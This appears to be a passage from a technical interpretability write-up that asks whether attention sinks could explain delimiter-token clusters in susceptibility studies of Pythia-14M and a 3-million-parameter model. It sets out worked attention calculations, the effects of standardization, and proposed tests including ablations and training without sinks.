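Information stored at a full stop could help to separate two Pythia-14M clusters that both follow one, the newlines in C189 and the sentence openings in C280. If the full stop stored whether the paragraph was complete, later layers could use that to choose between a newline and another sentence. The model makes this prediction at the full stop, so no other token would have to attend to the full stop.

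But this mechanism applies only after the model has read the punctuation mark, so it can't directly explain clusters in which the mark is the target, such as decimal points or the commas between email addresses. In those clusters, any stored information would have to come from earlier punctuation, and a closer cue, such as the digit or address just before the target, is often enough to predict the mark.

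## What a sink explanation predicts and how to test it

The bracket-matching and counting explanations each specify which tokens a head should attend to and which targets it should help predict. The sink explanation needs similar detail before we can compare it with them. So far, any link between sinks and susceptibilities is only an inference from their definitions.

### From attention to susceptibility

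Since a target can't be its own sink, a sink can affect the prediction only through attention to the context. If a head at the last position puts a share a of its attention on a sink, its output before the final matrix is

o = a · v_sink + (1 − a) · v_rest

where v_sink is the sink's value vector and v_rest is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If v_sink is close to zero, the size of the output depends mainly on 1 − a.

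Suppose that the head can see ten tokens, a sink with a logit of 4 and nine others with logits of 0. A small change to the head's query or key weights could move the sink's logit up or down:

| Sink's logit | Attention on the sink | Attention on each other token | Attention on the other nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 3.4% | 31% |
| 4 | 86% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.6% | 6% |

Lowering the sink's logit from 4 to 3 roughly doubles the attention weight on everything else, and so roughly doubles the head's output. A change this large is realistic for the 3-million-parameter model. With γ at 300, each model weight would vary by about 0.06 if only the pull towards the trained weights acted on it. That could move a logit by roughly 0.9 if the entries of the key are about 1 in size, although the loss term makes large changes rarer.

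Raising and lowering the logit don't cancel out. The other nine tokens gain 17 percentage points when the logit falls to 3 but lose only 8 when it rises to 5. This matters because the trained weights lie near a minimum, where the average loss tends to rise whichever way the logit moves. Ji and colleagues point out, in a similar expansion of the loss, that terms which change sign with the perturbation average out.

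Suppose that logits of 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, and that the average loss is 0.1 higher at 3 and 5 than at 4. The loss on one target rises by 0.168 at 3 and falls by 0.084 at 5, in line with the attention on the other tokens. The covariance is about 0.0009, so the sink contributes −0.0009 to the susceptibility. For a target that becomes more likely when the head attends to the other tokens, with the two changes reversed, it contributes +0.0009. (Both figures leave out the average-loss term, which is the same for every target.)

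Both targets could follow the same context, so a sink can help separate them only because the head's output affects their probabilities differently.

A stronger sink doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. With a logit of 8, the sink takes 99.7% of the attention, and moving the logit by one unit in either direction has about 1/26 of the effect it has in a head with a weaker sink. The usual sink metric therefore can't show which of two heads influences the susceptibilities more.

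### Three routes to a delimiter group

The sink may be a delimiter earlier in the context. If a head uses the first full stop as its sink, as in LLaMA2-7B, it attends differently once the text contains a full stop. The model might then respond differently to a closing bracket in the first sentence than to one in the fifth. This alone would divide a group of brackets. The sink could create such a group only if its strength differed between contexts that lead to brackets and contexts that lead to other targets.

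The last token of the context can also determine which heads are dormant, because it supplies the query. This would group pairs that share a last token, even if their targets differ. Gordon and colleagues list two such clusters in Pythia-14M, variable names after a multiplication sign (C58) and digits after the exponent operator `**` (C143), but neither is a delimiter group. The clusters of opening brackets after function names have a single target token after various names, so a shared last token can't explain them.

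The way Baker and colleagues estimate susceptibilities complicates this second route:

χ ≈ −mean[ φ · (ℓ − L) ] + mean[ φ ] · mean′[ ℓ − L ]

Only the head's weights vary in the plain means, while all weights vary in mean′. If a dormant head's weights have no effect on the loss for some targets, the head's susceptibility should by definition be the same for all such targets. But the estimate still changes with the target, in proportion to how much the target's loss rises when all weights vary. A sink in one head could therefore change every other head's estimated susceptibilities by making a prediction more or less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the model.

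In LLaMA2-7B, a long run of a repeated token produces several sinks, and a run of spaces might do the same. If each sink has a logit of 4 and nine other tokens have logits of 0, those nine together receive 14% of the attention with one sink, 7.6% with two, 4.0% with four and 2.0% with eight. Each added sink reduces their share by less, from 6.5 percentage points for the second to 0.3 for the eighth.

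If the spacing fin arises this way, its susceptibilities should change quickly over the first few spaces and then level off. Counting predicts a different pattern, because the model has to tell seven spaces from eight to find the end of an eight-space indentation, and extra sinks make almost no difference at that point.

### What standardization removes

Both susceptibility studies standardize their data before they look for structure, and this removes some of the effects that a sink could have. Baker and colleagues split each susceptibility into a part that depends on the target and a part that depends only on the head:

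χ = −Cov[ φ, ℓ ] + Cov[ φ, L ]

Subtracting a head's mean over all pairs removes the second part and any sink effect that is the same for every pair. Centring the rows as well, as in the Pythia-14M study, removes any effect that is the same in every component.

The table shows what happens to a sink that adds 1 to some susceptibilities. It assumes two heads, A and B, with the same spread, and equal numbers of brackets and word starts.

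| What the sink adds 1 to | Brackets in A and B after centring columns | Brackets in A and B after also centring rows |
|---|---|---|
| Both targets in both heads | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both targets in head A only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Brackets in both heads | +0.5, +0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Brackets in head A only | +0.5, 0 | +0.25, −0.25 |

Only the last effect survives both steps. A sink can therefore create a cluster in Pythia-14M only if its effect differs across both targets and heads. In the 3-million-parameter model, where researchers centred only the columns, the effect only has to differ across targets.

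Scaling can make an effect that is equal in two heads look like a difference between them. Gordon and colleagues divide each column by its standard deviation before centring the rows. If a sink adds 1 in two heads whose standard deviations are 1 and 2, the scaled effects are 1 and 0.5, and centring the row leaves +0.25 and −0.25. Comparisons of heads should therefore use the raw values as well as the standardized ones.

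A sink explanation of a delimiter group makes these predictions:

- Some heads have a sink in the group's contexts, and their attention to it differs from that in comparable contexts.
- Those heads separate the group from other pairs more strongly than the remaining heads do.
- Members of the group whose contexts have a weak sink, or none, lie further from the other members.
- The group weakens or disappears in a model without sinks.

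### Sinks in the same checkpoint and contexts

The test that needs the least compute comes first, because a negative result would make the others unnecessary. It runs each context through the trained model once, without sampling weights. Researchers would record how much attention each head gives from the last position to every visible token. They would also record the lengths of the sink's value vector and the head's output to see which heads are dormant, and check the hidden states for massive activations.

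The test has to use the same checkpoint and inputs as the susceptibility study. For the 3-million-parameter model, these are the checkpoint at step 49,900 and contexts of up to 1,023 tokens, with a start token at the beginning of each. If no head has even a weak sink in a group's contexts, the sink explanation fails for that group.

The angle between queries and keys is also worth recording. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than those of other tokens but still draws heavy attention, because the queries point in nearly the same direction as that key. In such a model, weight changes that rotate the queries away from this key would shift the most attention to other tokens.

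Researchers should repeat the measurements at some of the sampled weight settings, because a sink that is strong in the trained model might be absent from most of the samples. The susceptibilities would then describe the effects of losing the sink, not of small changes in its strength.

### Comparing heads

If sinks create a group, the heads that separate it should be the ones whose attention to the sink changes most. For each head, researchers could calculate the group's mean standardized susceptibility and the difference in attention to the sink between the group's contexts and matched contexts. They would then correlate the absolute values of these two numbers across heads, because attention released from the sink can make a target more or less likely.

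The small number of heads limits this test. With 16 heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level, and with Pythia-14M's 24 heads it has to exceed about 0.40. If researchers tested all 510 clusters at that level, about 25 would pass by chance.

A significant correlation could also have a more general cause. Ji and colleagues compared changes in the local shape of the loss with changes in the causal effects of Pythia-1B's components during training. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, but this largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model. So to support the sink explanation, a sink correlation would need to be stronger for the delimiter group than for other groups in the same heads.

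Baker and colleagues report a mean susceptibility for space targets in GitHub code of −1.49 in head 0:0 and −1.89 in head 0:1. Sinks could explain this difference only if the two heads use their sinks differently before spaces. But 0:1 is a previous-token head, so it might respond more strongly just because the previous token helps to predict a space.

### Splitting a group by its contexts

Researchers can also keep the kind of target fixed and vary the sink. If the sink is at a delimiter, they can divide the group into contexts with and without that sink. In the 3-million-parameter model, every context contains the start token, so to test a sink at that token they would have to compare contexts with strong and weak attention to it.

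Slashes would make a good pilot case. On text from Hacker News, Baker and colleagues found two peaks in head 1:7's susceptibilities for the target `/`. Slashes in web addresses had positive values, while those in phrases such as "saving/committing" had negative ones. The head and target are the same, so the difference must come from the context. If 1:7 attends equally to its sink in both cases, the amount of attention on the sink can't explain the two peaks.

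The two halves of a split group need similar context lengths. Susceptibilities tend to rise with length, most steeply in heads 1:0 to 1:5, and a longer context is more likely to contain a delimiter that serves as a sink. If the lengths differ, an effect of length could look like an effect of the sink.

Conductance needs a similar correction, because splitting a cluster turns some of its internal links into external ones. If a cluster has a conductance of 0.2 and researchers split it in half at random, each half has a conductance of about 0.6. They should therefore compare a split by sink with many random splits, not with the intact cluster.

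### Replacing massive activations

The next test is to replace massive activations first with zero and then with their mean, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did in LLaMA2, and measure the loss on each kind of target. If zeroing raises the loss more on the group's targets than on other targets that were equally easy to predict, the group's targets depend on the large values. If replacing the activations with their mean has no such effect, a constant value is enough.

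In Pythia-14M, this test would have to use the largest persistent activations, because none has so far reached the usual threshold for massive activations. The 3-million-parameter model may have no such activations to replace.

Testing whether differences in attention to the sink matter requires a different intervention from mean replacement. Researchers could fix a head's attention on the sink at its average over all contexts and rescale its other attention weights to fill the remainder. The sink would remain, but attention to it would no longer vary between contexts. If this raised loss more on the delimiter group than on its controls, that would support a causal role for this variation.

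Such edits can create combinations of values that never occur in normal use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses this problem for activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. The copied state may not fit its new context, several circuits may produce the same behaviour, and correlated variables may change together. The paper recommends combining patching with ablation and control patches of unrelated states. For the sink explanation, a suitable control would apply the same change to an ordinary token that receives a similar amount of attention.

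### Training a model without sinks

The most decisive test would compare ordinary models with models trained without token sinks. Training with either sigmoid attention or extra keys has largely removed first-token sinks in larger models, but nobody appears to have tried either method in the 3-million-parameter architecture. Removing an extra key after training wouldn't be an adequate test, because Gu and colleagues found that this damages performance considerably.

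A group that remained in these models might still depend on which heads are inactive in which contexts, so researchers would also have to measure the heads' outputs.

The test should use the same pairs in every model and measure how well the original groups hold together, as Gordon and colleagues did when they compared Pythia models of different sizes. Comparing individual heads by number would be misleading because the induction heads have different numbers in different copies of the 3-million-parameter model. They are 1:6 and 1:7 in the original copy, 1:0 in the second, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth.

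The test would take a modest amount of compute. Baker and colleagues used 16 GPUs for 50 hours each to compute the per-token susceptibilities of four copies, or about 200 GPU-hours per copy. Doing the same for four copies of each alternative would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, plus the training.

### Controls and possible outcomes

Each delimiter group needs a comparison group with different targets but similar size, average loss and context length. The variable names in C58 and the digits in C143 are candidates, because they also depend closely on the last token. Random sets of heads would show how often a match with the sink heads occurs by chance, and repeating the test on models trained with different seeds would show whether the result is specific to one model.

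Sampling without the loss provides another control. Under this control, Gordon and colleagues no longer found a cluster for the opening bracket of HTML tags, although they still found one for `</`, which begins closing tags. The trained model has the same sinks whether or not the sampling uses the loss. Unless the sampling noise destroys those sinks, they cannot by themselves explain a group that disappears in this control.

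| Test | Sink explanation | Rival mechanism alone | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to sinks in the group's contexts | Differs from matched contexts | No sink, or no difference | Differs from matched contexts |
| Heads that separate the group | Those whose attention to the sink changes most | Those that match brackets, count or do another relevant task | The same heads do both |
| Members with a weak sink or none | Leave the group or lie at its edge | Stay in the group | Lie somewhat further apart |
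| Zeroing massive activations (if present) | Extra loss on the group's targets, if the group depends on these values | No more loss than on controls | Some extra loss |
| Holding attention to the sink constant | Extra loss on the group's targets | No more loss than on controls | Some extra loss |
| Training without token sinks | Group disappears in all seeds | Group remains | Group remains but is less distinct |

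A bracket-matching head that uses a sink when no bracket is open would fit the last column. In that case, only training a model without token sinks could show whether the group depends on the sink.

### Weight changes and activation changes

The tests intervene on both weights and activations, and the relation between these two kinds of intervention is only partly known. Ji and colleagues prove that changing the weights of a single component, such as a head, gives exactly the same predictions as patching the resulting change in its output into the original network. The weight change is therefore equivalent to an activation intervention that varies with the input.

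Zeroing a massive activation differs from slightly changing one head's weights, because it replaces the activation with the same value in every context and affects every later component that reads the hidden state. A group's targets could therefore respond strongly to zeroing but hardly at all to small changes in any one head's weights, or the reverse. Baker and colleagues found hardly any correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects, so disagreement between the two methods would not by itself refute a sink explanation.

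Ji and colleagues point out that intervention results also depend on the replacement value, how components are grouped and how success is measured. Backup heads can take over when researchers remove the head that normally does a task, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head had no role.

A closer comparison would separate the effect of changes in the head's attention from the effect of changes in its value and output matrices. For every sampled setting of the weights, researchers could compute the target's loss once with the head's new attention weights and once with those of the trained model, so that only the value and output matrices vary. If the group remained just as distinct in the second calculation, changes in attention to the sink couldn't be its cause. The group might still depend on dormancy, because the fixed attention weights would still differ between contexts.

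### Sampling error

Noise in the susceptibilities could hide a real link with sinks or blur the boundaries of a group. Baker and colleagues tested the stability of their principal components with 10 independent selections of 20,000 tokens from each dataset. This measures the error from the choice of tokens but not from the choice of weight samples.

A weak correlation between a head's effect and a target's loss would have a standard error of about 0.05 if all 400 draws behind each susceptibility were independent, but about 0.16 if successive draws were so similar that they amounted to only 40 independent ones. Gordon and colleagues took 55 sampling steps between draws, which should make successive draws less similar. A simple check would be to compute the susceptibilities separately from two pairs of chains and keep only the groups that appear in both pairs.

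In a model trained without sinks, the loss may rise more or less steeply around the trained weights than in a model with sinks, so the same sampling settings could change its predictions by a different amount. If sampling disrupted predictions only in the model without sinks, and a delimiter group disappeared only there, the sampling might be the cause rather than the missing sinks. Researchers would have to adjust the settings until the samples preserved predictions equally well in both models, then compare the groups again.
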